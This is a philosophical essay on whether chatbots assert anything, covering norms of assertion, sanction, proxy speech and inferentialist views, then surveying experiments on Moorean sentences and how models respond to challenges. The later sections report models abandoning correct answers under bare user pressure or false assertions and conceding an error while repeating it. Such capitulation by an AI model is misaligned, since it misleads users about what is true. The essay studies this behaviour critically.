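Suppose a friend called Amanda Guinzburg's essay "stunning" and then admitted that she had never opened it. Guinzburg could object that the friend had no right to say so. Her objection would appeal to a norm of assertion, which applies to the friend even though she broke it. Williams and Bayne quote Peter Pagin's comparison with chess: nobody can play the game unless its rules are in force, and nobody can assert anything unless the norm of assertion is in force and applies to the utterance. Whether a chatbot asserts anything therefore depends on what puts the norm in force for a speaker.

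Some philosophers think that a speaker is bound by a norm of assertion only if she understands it or deliberately commits herself to it. On either view, whether a chatbot can be bound depends on whether language models understand or intend anything. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) instead require that a speaker's outputs have a descriptive function and that those it interacts with be able to sanction the speaker.

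### What the outputs are for

The outputs of a model that has only been pre-trained may have no function beyond being statistically probable. Such a model has not failed at anything if it follows one quiz question with several more. Butlin and Viebahn think fine-tuning can change this. Developers have trained some models for correctness, or for "groundedness", which roughly means that reliable sources support the model's outputs. The replies of these models may have acquired the function of being true or informative.

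Not all fine-tuning gives a chatbot's replies a descriptive function. If raters reward flattery, the function of a reply like "stunning" may be to please. Frequent errors are less of a problem. A smoke alarm that mostly goes off for burnt toast still has the function of warning people about fires, and a chatbot's replies could likewise have a descriptive function even if they often fail to perform it. They would lack it only if truth had played no part in which replies the training favoured.

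A chatbot also writes stories, asks questions and makes recommendations, so at most some of its outputs have a descriptive function. Williams and Bayne point out that people already make this distinction. Those who complain that chatbots "hallucinate" assume that some outputs present things as facts, and nobody makes that complaint about a short story the user asked for.

A thermometer's readings also have a descriptive function, but few people think thermometers make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn must therefore rely mainly on their other requirement to distinguish assertions from such readings.

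### Losing credibility

The sanction they have in mind is a loss of credibility. It involves three conditions:

1. *Tracking*: the speaker's interlocutors keep track of how credible it is.
2. *Sensitivity*: the speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. *Cost*: losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

A plumber who assures a customer that a boiler is safe satisfies all three. Her customers remember whether she was right, she knows this and so checks the boiler before she speaks, and she will lose work if she becomes known as careless.

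Chatbots satisfy the tracking condition fairly easily, since users can notice how often a particular chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call users' attitude "quasi-trust", which they think goes beyond relying on a good record because users also expect the machine to meet a standard. It is a little unclear what users are tracking, though, because a company can replace the network behind a chatbot overnight and keep the name, whereas the plumber is one person with one reputation.

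Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may satisfy the sensitivity condition as well, because human judgements of credibility during fine-tuning shape what a model is disposed to produce. But the plumber responds to her own customers, whereas the people who judge a chatbot's outputs are mostly not the people it later talks to. A chatbot's network usually changes only when the company retrains it, so a user who stops believing the chatbot may have no effect on it.

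Within a conversation, chatbots do say things that a speaker who cares about her reputation would say. *Beyond Bullshit* includes a reply in which a chatbot promises to provide correct information this time and adds, "Your trust is important to me". In another example, a user asked DuckDuckGo's chatbot for links to its sources. The chatbot could not provide any and apologised for the inconvenience. When the user asked why not, it offered some reasons and then repeated the apology. Someone who repeats an apology word for word gives little sign of having understood the complaint, so these examples are weak evidence that chatbots are sensitive to their reputation, and no evidence that losing trust is bad for them.

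Butlin and Viebahn deny that today's chatbots satisfy the cost condition. They explain why the condition is needed with the example of a thermometer that has a button for people to press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its credibility and it responds to their feedback, but it still seems wrong to say that it asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn think this is because it has no interest in being believed. They don't offer a general theory of interests, but they suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that either is true of chatbots.

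### Whether a sanction has to be bad for the speaker

The thermometer is a poor test of the cost condition because it differs from human speakers in many other ways. Williams and Bayne note that it can't defend or explain a reading, doesn't switch between stating and asking, and has nothing much like a belief. They think we would feel less sure that it asserted nothing if an engineer added all of this. If so, our original confidence may have had little to do with its lack of interests.

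A better test would remove only the threat of a sanction. Suppose a dying man tells his daughter where he hid the family's savings. He won't live to lose any credibility, but he has plainly asserted something. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that their condition concerns what a speaker is capable of, not what is at stake each time, and that the man is the kind of being whom a loss of credibility can harm. This reply is fair, but it makes the condition harder to motivate. If the man can assert something when no sanction threatens him, it isn't obvious why a speaker whom no sanction could ever threaten could not.

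Sanctions can also be understood without reference to harm. Weiner (2020), in *A Credibility-Backed Norm for Testimony*, proposes that when someone violates the norm of testimony, it is appropriate for her to lose some credibility for what she says in future. He classes this with other sanctions that take away a power, in this case the power to make people believe things by telling them. A club treasurer who loses the power to sign cheques has been sanctioned even if she is glad to be rid of the job. A chatbot can lose the power to make people believe things, whether or not it has interests.

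A thermometer can also lose credibility, since nobody will consult it once it has been wrong often enough. Anyone who uses Weiner's idea to defend chatbot assertion therefore has to say how penalising a speaker differs from sensibly ignoring a bad instrument. The obvious answer is that the speaker has something to lose, but that is the cost condition again. Another answer is that people blame speakers but not instruments, which only helps if it is appropriate to blame a chatbot.

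Perhaps the speaker's risk matters because it gives hearers a reason to believe what the speaker tells them. The idea comes from biology, where a peacock's tail burdens every male but presumably burdens males of low genetic quality more, so a splendid tail is evidence of good genes. *Assertions* explains how Green applies similar reasoning to speech, where anyone who asserts something becomes liable to lose credibility. If the risk matters for this reason, a speaker without interests could still be worth believing for another, such as training that made its answers more accurate. When a chatbot loses credibility, its company loses customers. But a thermometer's manufacturer would also lose customers if people stopped trusting the thermometer, so the company's loss gives us no reason to regard the chatbot as the one who asserts.

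The cost condition also makes assertion hard to detect. Two chatbots could have exactly the same conversations with equally watchful users, and only the one with interests would be asserting anything. Some people will think that this counts against the condition. It may not, because lying is hard to detect in a similar way: two people can say the same false thing in the same tone, and only the one who disbelieves it is lying. My feeling that the thermometer isn't a speaker is

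 a common one, but it doesn't show which of the thermometer's many deficiencies is responsible.

### Having goals of one's own

Reto Gubelmann also appeals to interests, but he reaches the same conclusion through an argument about action. He is an unusual opponent of chatbot assertion because he is sympathetic to the idea that models can handle meaning. *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann 2024) addresses the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols could get their meaning from anything except more symbols. Gubelmann traces the problem to the theory that the mind is a kind of computer, and argues that it arises for natural language only on a questionable theory of meaning. If norms of use give words their meaning, then people who follow those norms leave regularities in their writing that a model can learn. Gubelmann therefore sees no limit in principle to how well models can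 perform linguistic tasks, although he denies that a model understands meaning on a view like Brandom's.

Gubelmann argues that speakers must be able to perform speech acts and that language models cannot, because speech acts are actions, actions require intentions, and language models have none. To show that they have no intentions, he asks whether we can distinguish a malfunction from a deliberately wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a hunter such bad advice that he will never catch a deer. If the chatbot had intentions, it would make sense to ask whether it had broken down or was protecting the deer. Gubelmann thinks the question makes sense only if protecting deer could be the chatbot's own goal, not one that somebody built into it.

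Following Kant, Gubelmann contrasts watches with organisms. A watchmaker decides what a watch is for, while even a single cell keeps itself going, and would stop being an organism if it didn't. Language models don't fit neatly on either side of this contrast. During training, a network develops its own way of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, without being told how. Gubelmann accepts that models have this autonomy over means. He denies that they have autonomy over ends, though he thinks they may be a first small step towards systems that do.

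The origin of a goal probably doesn't matter so much. A shop assistant who gives a false price on her manager's orders has lied, although the goal was the manager's. Gubelmann can reply that she made the goal her own by going along with it when she could have refused. But that reply needs an account of what it is to adopt a goal, and the comparison with a cell doesn't provide one. It is also unclear why staying alive should have anything to do with telling a tourist where the capital is, since someone who has lost all interest in staying alive can still give directions.

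### Cooperation and respect

Freiman and Miller ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it, but not when a computer produces the same words. The passengers learn the same thing from both and seem to learn it in the same way. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Mahrad Almotahari replies that they do not learn it in the same way. His argument goes like this:

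1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to transmit knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

Discursive respect is a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. It needn't involve admiration. A boxer respects his opponent's left hook in a similar sense when he takes care to allow for it. If a traveller asks which platform she needs, a speaker with discursive respect will try to tell her something relevant, informative and true.

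Almotahari supports (2) indirectly. Conversation is a joint activity, and when one participant does her share, the other ought to do his, or he is taking advantage of her. So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them the same, but we owe them none. You owe a friend an explanation if you walk away while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots, and Almotahari compares them to video game players who dislike hurting animals they know aren't real.

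Almotahari considers the objection that we might owe a chatbot nothing, however well it attends to our goals, because it can't be wronged. He holds that a state that doesn't oblige us to reciprocate isn't relevantly like discursive respect, since creating that obligation is part of what makes respect important. He suggests, as one possibility, that we owe respect to those whom disrespect can harm, for instance by making them feel small.

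This protects (2) but makes (5) less convincing. Almotahari is right that a traveller has less reason to take a speaker's word about the platform if she discovers that he doesn't care whether she catches her train. But if she discovered that he cared a great deal and was too serene to be hurt by rudeness, she would have no reason to doubt him. So knowledge may depend on the speaker's attention to the hearer's goals without depending on his vulnerability.

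The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari reserves "assertion" for a way of transmitting knowledge as part of a joint inquiry. He accepts that very young children make assertions in the everyday sense, although he doesn't think they can be cooperative speakers. A chatbot's answer might be an assertion in that sense too.

He also questions whether models know what their sentences mean. Following Michael Dummett, he compares truth to winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but had no idea that players try to win, wouldn't understand what winning is. Likewise, he thinks, understanding truth requires knowing how to aim at it in conversation, and models can't do this if they lack discursive respect. He grants that a violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play a sonata she can't play. But her ability would return if her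 hand healed, whereas a model would have to gain something it has never had. Even if he is right about the model's understanding, a sentence that inherits its content from other people's use of the words could still be true or false.

### A disagreement among Brandom's readers

Brandom's account seems well suited to chatbots, because it explains assertion by what speakers are committed and entitled to, with little reference to what goes on inside them. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, rest their case mainly on a different point, that models process language without relying on representations of the external world and Brandom's theory explains meaning without them too. They add that anyone who explains meaning by speakers' intentions, as Grice does, has to settle whether a model has a mind, whereas an inferentialist can leave that question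 open. They propose that truth, for a language model, is a matter of consensus, and that training on human feedback provides the norms. They admit some tensions, since Brandom's theory is about sentences and reasons while a network processes long lists of numbers.

Simonelli also argues, on inferentialist grounds, that a model might understand what it says without being conscious. He holds that to have a concept is to master a word's inferential role, and that training on text could in principle be enough for this.

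Both arguments are more persuasive about content than about assertion. A model could handle every inference from "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and still not be committed to any of them. When raters prefer one reply to another, they apply a norm to the model's output, but that alone does not show that the model has committed itself to anything.

Fenoglio thinks that no such argument could succeed for a model considered on its own. He describes conversations with chatbots as one-sided in three respects: only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what happens, and an output gets its standing from people taking it up. The output enters the score as something for people to assess, but the model neither keeps score nor appears on it as a player. He applies this even to research on whether models can report their own internal states. An accurate report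 would show that the state caused the words, but not that the model was accountable for them.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, also finds that language models conform to patterns of inference without making commitments. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes taking part in a practice governed by norms from being used by people within one. According to this paper, a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that it is prepared to defend. Rewarding or punishing the model would be meaningless, because it can't treat a reward as a reason or consider whether to accept it.

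Peter Wolfendale compares chatbots' outputs to rumours. People can repeat a rumour that a bank is about to fail, doubt it, or queue up to withdraw their money because of it, even if nobody vouches for it. The comparison captures how words can have content and consequences when no one in particular has asserted them. But people can ask a chatbot for its evidence, which they can't do with a rumour.

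Suppose a chatbot takes Marta's place in the conversation about Spain and, when Tom objects, gives the same reason she did. Ines can keep score as before. The chatbot can keep some sort of score too, for example by pointing out that Tom has contradicted himself. So the claim that chatbots are "not prepared to defend" what they say is wrong if it is about their behaviour.

A chatbot still differs from Marta. If she turns out to be wrong, Tom can bring it up next week, and she will have to admit it or explain herself. Many chatbots begin each conversation with no record of the last one, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a commitment to persist between them. Companies could change that by giving a chatbot a lasting memory. Fenoglio would say that even then Ines was only treating the chatbot as if it had commitments. To show that she was mistaken, he would need to say what more there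 is to being committed than being treated that way by people who keep score properly. MacFarlane complained that Brandom has no satisfactory definition of commitment. Without one, Arai and Tsugawa can't show that human feedback amounts to commitment, nor can their opponents show what is missing.

### Speaking for someone else

If chatbots can't answer for what they say, perhaps somebody else can. Philip Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Nickel thinks responsibility for artificial speech similarly lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department takes responsibility for whatever the system issues, so the system performs speech acts on the department's behalf.

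Proxy assertion works well for the fines but less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because usually nobody meant to say what it outputs. No one at OpenAI, for example, had an opinion of Guinzburg's essay. A company could endorse all its chatbot's outputs in advance, but few would want to.

Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty that applies even when there is a clear principal. Some proxies just read out a script, in which case only the principal asserts anything. Others, such as a spokesperson answering unanticipated questions, have to work out what the principal would say. Butlin and Viebahn think that these proxies make their own assertions about what the principal believes, and can be sanctioned if they get it wrong. A chatbot does far more than read out a script, but if it resembles the spokesperson, it has to meet all the requirements that the appeal to proxies was supposed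 to avoid. Chirag Arora seems to accept the comparison with a script reader, since Arora also counts talking clocks and thermometers as proxies.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxy accounts focus on the wrong kind of responsibility. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you are responsible to *her* for its being true, and she is the one who can complain if it isn't. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning after its owner takes it home. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology. But if it tells him that the sun is shining and it isn't, it would be silly for him to complain to Amazon, which would say that the device is still learning. Somebody seems to have made a false statement to him, but he can't hold anybody responsible for its truth. Löhr concludes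 that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, or accept that they don't speak and that we have no words for what they do. He prefers the first option.

The example relies heavily on the device's learning at home. The network behind a typical chatbot doesn't change as people use it, so the company has less of an excuse. Whether a company is legally liable for a chatbot's statements is a separate question from whether the company made them. Löhr also exaggerates how short of words we would be. Almotahari observes that people say a printer "says" the ink is low. They understand one another without deciding who is responsible to whom.

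### Playing along

Mallory thinks that we treat chatbots as speakers in a game of make-believe. Children may pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine for fun, but we can also use make-believe to learn about the prop itself. For example, someone who says that a town is on the heel of Italy pretends that the country is a boot in order to say where the town is. Mallory holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within the game, and that we can gain knowledge by playing along, much as we do from a scientific instrument.

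Mallory's view explains why conversations with chatbots feel like conversations, without crediting the chatbot with beliefs or commitments. Williams and Bayne's main objection is that it treats chatbots and calculators as the same kind of thing. For Mallory, a chatbot is simply a better prop for pretence than a calculator. Williams and Bayne think it is also closer to actually being a speaker.

If chatbots' words inherit content from human use, then Mallory's account also involves more make-believe than it needs. He could say that the answer "Madrid" is literally true and that only its being *asserted* is make-believe. This more plausible view would let Guinzburg say that ChatGPT's descriptions of her essays were really false, while she only played along with the idea that it had told her so. It would still have trouble with users who sincerely believe that the chatbot is telling them things,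 because they don't seem to be pretending.

### Toddlers and chatbots

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are proto-assertors. A child who can take a few unsteady steps isn't yet a walker, but it would be misleading to say that she can't walk. Speech also develops gradually. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "Zoo!", she seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo. Yet she may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is and little idea of what her listener knows.

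They argue that many objections to chatbot assertion show only that a chatbot has some feature of assertion to a limited degree. For example, blind people can partly understand the word "red" from how others use it, so a text-only model might partly understand it too. Butlin and Viebahn's results fit the same pattern, because a chatbot that meets two of the three conditions has part of what sanctionability requires.

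| | Thermometer with a button | Toddler | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others track its credibility | Yes | Loosely | Yes |
| Responds to correction | Recalibrates | Learns from carers | Yes, in training and often in conversation |
| Losing credibility is bad for it | No | Not in any robust sense | No, according to Butlin and Viebahn |
| Defends and explains what it says | No | Hardly | Yes, often well |
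| Switches between stating, asking and pretending | No | To some extent | Yes |

A thermometer also satisfies two of the three conditions, which might seem to make the proposal absurd. Williams and Bayne answer that it has almost none of the other features. They suspect that toddlers are closer to full assertion than chatbots are.

Green and Michel doubt that a speech act can come in degrees. You have either promised to return a book or you haven't, and they think the same is true of asserting. Williams and Bayne can accept that each assertion is all or nothing while holding that the capacity to assert develops gradually, as the capacity to walk does. But we still have to decide whether a particular utterance is an assertion. A user who relies on a chatbot's wrong answer wants to know whether he has grounds for complaint against the chatbot, and being told that it is partly an assertor doesn't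 help him much.

The comparison with toddlers is also appealing partly because toddlers grow up. Adults take "Zoo!" seriously partly because the child is learning to answer for what she says. Sellars thought that we treat a beginner's first noises as words in anticipation of what will follow. A chatbot isn't growing up, and its successor will be a different network. Williams and Bayne define proto-assertion by the features a speaker has now, so their definition doesn't depend on this part of the comparison. Without that part, though, "proto-assertion" is mainly a useful name for having some of the features and not others.

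### Chatbots as full speakers

Cappelen and Dever would not accept that chatbots make only partial assertions. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they suggest that existing theories of assertion are too closely modelled on human beings, and predict that a more abstract theory would apply to machines as well. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither supply the new theory nor show that it would be better than the old ones. This objection is reasonable, because one could make a theory of assertion apply to almost anything by removing enough conditions.

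*Going Whole Hog* argues more directly, from ordinary descriptions of ChatGPT to claims about its mind. If ChatGPT answers questions, it knows things. If it knows things, it has beliefs, and if it acts, it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever reject the objection that ChatGPT is just a program that predicts words. They argue that a low-level description of how something works doesn't show what it can't do, since a person can also be described as just a collection of cells.

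The argument depends on its opening description of ChatGPT as answering questions. Almotahari would say that ChatGPT "answers" questions only in the loose sense in which a security system "deliberates" before it unlocks a door, and that nothing about knowledge follows from this. Cappelen and Dever insist that the description is literally true. Their claim is more credible for chatbots than it would be for a security system, because chatbots do a greater variety of things. But someone who doubts that chatbots assert anything will also doubt that they answer questions, since answering a question normally means asserting something.

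If Cappelen and Dever are right that chatbots have desires, they might meet Butlin and Viebahn's cost condition, because a chatbot that wanted to be believed would have something to lose. But desires may not be enough, since a chess program pursues checkmate in some sense, and few people think losing is bad for it.

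## Experiments on what models do with the norms of speech

Philosophers on both sides of premise (3), that language models recognise no rules, make claims about how chatbots behave. Some say that chatbots defend and retract their answers impressively well, while others say that they are not prepared to defend anything. Researchers have begun to measure this behaviour, and their results bear on the premise if recognising a rule makes some difference to what a speaker does. Most of the experiments concern norms of assertion rather than the rules for words, so they test only part of the premise.

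### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. But nobody can sensibly assert it. G. E. Moore, who discussed such sentences in 1942, explained that anyone who asserts something implies that she believes it, so the second half clashes with the act of asserting the first. There is no clash when the speaker isn't asserting the first half, so a pupil who has to read "It is raining" from a worksheet can add that she doesn't believe it without puzzling anyone.

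Someone who knew only the conditions under which the sentence is true would find nothing wrong with it. *Assertion and Belief* therefore used such sentences to test whether models take the act of asserting into account. It covered 12 models, each tested with and without written reasoning before the answer. Eleven were open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

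They started from 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and turned each into a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ending "but that's okay" and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". They told each model that Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether what she said made sense. Except for Haiku with reasoning, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often. People gave the same ranking in an earlier study.

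The models might just have memorised that sentences of this form are bad. To check, the researchers reworded the second half in three ways and inserted harmless material between the two halves, such as a remark that the back gate is closed too. No family accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals, though a few individual models did. Gemma's largest model, for example, accepted "but I don't think it is" more often, perhaps because people also use this to mean "I think it isn't".

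They then put the same sentence in a different situation, in which a teacher asks each pupil to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's line says that the side gate is closed. The table shows the change in acceptance, in percentage points, compared with cases where Robin made the statement in her own voice.

| What Robin says in class | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
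| The Moorean sentence, with its first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| The coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

If the classroom had just made models more lenient, acceptance should have risen by similar amounts in all three rows, and it did not. Most of the models evidently respond to the difference between asserting a sentence, as the tour guide does, and reading it out, as the sound engineer does.

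### A model of Robin and her listener

The paradox is famous, so a language model could reach the right verdict by repeating what philosophers have written about it. To find out whether the verdicts instead came from reasoning about Robin, the researchers used the Rational Speech Act framework. This is a mathematical model of conversation in which a speaker picks a sentence that is informative about her situation, and a listener infers the situation from the sentence.

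In their simplest example, Robin can say that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or the Moorean sentence. There are four situations she might be in:

1. The gate is closed. Robin has checked, and she believes that it is.
2. The gate is closed. Robin has no evidence and no view.
3. The gate is closed and her evidence shows it, but she believes that it is open.
4. The gate is open, and she believes that it is. She is reading out a note that says it is closed.

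A sentence tells the listener more if it is true in fewer situations, so each sentence gets a weight:

weight = permission ÷ number of situations in which the sentence is true

Permission is 1 if Robin may say the sentence in her situation and 0 if not. The probability that she says a sentence is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

In situation 2, which is Moore's own case, Robin can choose among three sentences if she may say anything true. "The gate is closed" is true in three of the four situations, so its weight is 1/3. "I don't know" and the Moorean sentence are each true in two, so each has a weight of 1/2. (In situation 3 her belief is false, so she doesn't know.) The weights add up to 4/3, which gives probabilities of 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. Under this rule, Robin would often say the sentence that Moore found absurd.

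A norm of assertion corrects this. If Robin may assert only what she believes, or only what her evidence supports, she may not say that the gate is closed, so she may not say the Moorean sentence either. She can only say that she doesn't know. A listener who hears the Moorean sentence and assumes that Robin follows the norm can rule out situation 2.

The two norms differ on situation 3. For example, Robin has read the engineers' reports on a glass skywalk but can't stop believing that it will give way. A norm of evidence lets her say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." A norm of belief forbids this but permits her to say that the skywalk is *not* safe.

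The experiment used 12 situations drawn from the models' suggestions about why someone might say such things. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation. These ratings describe the model's "speaker". In separate prompts, the model rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. These ratings describe its "listener".

The speakers respected a norm of assertion. In Moore's own case, none of them would say the Moorean sentence or claim that the gate was closed. The Qwen, Gemma and Haiku speakers fitted the norm of belief best, while K2's fitted the norms of belief and evidence equally well when the models reasoned. Almost all of them would say that the skywalk wasn't safe, contrary to Robin's evidence.

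But the listeners often failed to apply the norm. They should have ruled out every situation in which the same model, as speaker, would never say the Moorean sentence. They failed to do so in 2% to 34% of these situations without reasoning, depending on the family, and in 27% to 58% with reasoning. Speaker and listener matched in every situation for only three models without reasoning and one with it.

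The models' written reasoning seemed to explain why. In 70% of the traces about a Moorean sentence with no context, the model named the paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence for that reason. No trace contained an inference from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she might assert. The researchers conclude that models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

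I don't think this quite follows.

The four sentences are the same in every situation, so a model that had learned only facts about sentences could not vary its ratings with Robin's evidence and beliefs, as the speakers did. The result suggests that models have expectations about speakers but often fail to use them when they interpret what someone says.

Some of the mismatch may also come from how the researchers measured it. They treated small speaker probabilities as zero, to allow for models that rate an impossible remark 1 instead of 0. But a remark that is unlikely in every situation can still be good evidence for one of them. Suppose a model really gives Robin a 4% chance of saying the Moorean sentence in the skywalk case and a 1% chance in each of the other 11 situations. A listener who initially thought all 12 situations equally likely should, after hearing the sentence, give the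 skywalk case a probability of 4/15, or about 27%.

A listener also doesn't have to assume that everyone shares her norm. Someone who would never assert anything against her own beliefs can still understand why another person might say the Moorean sentence about the skywalk. The researchers class that sentence as acceptable there, so by their standard many of the mismatched listeners answered correctly.

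The reasoning traces are weak evidence too, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer. Even if the traces are accurate, "sincere assertion implies belief" is a rule about speakers, and a model that cites it can at least state it. Sellars thought that people learn in the opposite order, conforming to the patterns of a language long before they can talk about its rules. Models differ from children in this respect, but a model that can state a rule still recognises it in at least one sense.

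The researchers did not test the largest proprietary models, which they acknowledge may differ. They also had no human results for the speaker and listener task, so it isn't clear how well people's two sets of ratings would match.

### Defending a claim

Judging Robin's assertions is different from standing by one's own. Brandom's scorekeeping describes how speakers ought to respond to a challenge, and a bad player is still a player, so no single failure would show that a model keeps no score. But a competent scorekeeper should show a recognisable pattern. If Tom only asks Marta whether she is sure, he has given her no reason to change her mind, and she should drop her claim only if she finds that she can't support it. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) states two similar conditions for models: pressure alone should not change their answers, and a change in the evidence should. (The second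 condition is reasonable only where the new evidence favours a different answer.)

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put multiple-choice questions to four small open models and answered every reply, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, was right 66% of the time at first. When it had room for a full reply to the challenge, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so the challenge raised its accuracy:

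0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 = 5.7 percentage points

When Lee cut the model's replies off after 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its errors and its accuracy did not improve. This fits the scorekeeping picture fairly well, because a challenge invites the speaker to look for reasons, and a model that must answer at once has no room to look for them. The picture fits less well with how many right answers the model gave up when nobody had offered a reason against them. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain this, since the model abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

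Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, began about 80% of its full replies to general-knowledge questions with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. It often told the user that its answer was wrong and then repeated it, so Ines would have to record two incompatible commitments.

Larger models seem to handle bare challenges better. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, challenged eight models on their answers to trivia questions. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, abandoned five right answers for every wrong one it corrected. The ratio was 0.7 at 14 billion parameters. In the Llama family, it fell from 3.6 to 1.0. These results refuted the researchers' prediction that challenges would do more harm than good at every size.

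Even large models differ widely in how readily they give in to false assertions. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about computer-generated images. They made 32,270 challenges and compared the results with how often answers changed without one. A user's false assertions raised the rate at which models gave up right answers by 6 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash held firmest, but it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 was nearly as firm and accepted many more. A model can therefore score well on resisting pressure by being stubborn, and neither stubbornness nor giving in is a response to reasons.

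### Responding to reasons

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of a user's challenge, such as asking again or saying that the model is wrong, from the effect of any alternative answer the user supplies. On short factual questions, the supplied answer accounted for nearly all of the effect. A right answer corrected many errors whether or not the user also said "you are wrong", and a plausible wrong answer replaced many right ones. Tran also followed 81 errors that one model had not corrected when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of them and starting a fresh conversation corrected none, but supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%.

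This seems to conflict with Lee's finding that a bare challenge can repair errors. But Tran asked for brief answers and offered no options to choose from, so the models had less chance to check their work. On Brandom's account, when two claims clash, one of the speakers should give a reason, but Tran's models often adopted the new answer without one.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found two opposite biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models stuck too firmly to an answer because they had given it, and they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed. A rational listener would avoid both mistakes, but people make versions of both, and we don't conclude from this that people recognise no norms.

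All these figures depend on how researchers ask. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) varied evidence and pressure separately around the same proposition, for example by adding a relevant medical finding or just a manager's wish for a particular conclusion. Differences between models changed with the answer format and the comparison condition. Some instructions that made a model less likely to follow pressure also made it move in the opposite direction, so it was still responding to the pressure.

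The clearest test of scorekeeping removes one reason for a claim and leaves another. In an example from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026), a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. B has both, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws B's priority. B is still the right choice, because a speaker who loses one reason for a claim is still entitled to it if another reason is good enough.

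Ten open models chose correctly every time before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. When the models wrote a brief reason first, the lower figure rose to 74.5%. Asking them to consider the remaining evidence helped much less, by an average of 3.2 points across four kinds of task. The same weakness appeared in two sets of logic problems, but not in a task about tracking events.

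The models seem to have treated the loss of a reason for a claim as the loss of the claim itself. A more charitable explanation is possible for some of the errors. People rarely announce that a consideration no longer counts unless this makes a difference, so a model that has learned from human conversation might treat the announcement as evidence that the answer has changed. Those errors would then come from misplaced sensitivity to how people talk rather than from indifference to reasons.

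### Retraction and consistency

Speakers must also retract assertions that turn out to be false. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) cites MacFarlane's version of this norm, which requires a speaker to retract an earlier assertion if its content is not true as assessed from her present context. The three small open models in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) retracted only 1.5% to 26% of their wrong answers, even though their replies to separate questions indicated that they could identify these answers as wrong. Most of their retractions were warranted, since 77% to 99% of the answers they retracted were wrong.

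Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to a single conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Claude opposed a ban on AI companions, partly because they offer "genuine comfort". Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions worsen mental health and social withdrawal. Claude agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claim and would make a ban easier to defend, but never said the claim had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described revising its position but did not actually revise it.

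The test was a little unfair because Muhammad had made up the studies. A person who knows that evidence is only stipulated can reasonably say what she would conclude *if* it were real, and a good scorekeeper would not record a new commitment for that. Muhammad's case would be stronger if Claude had read the results of real studies and still given only a conditional answer.

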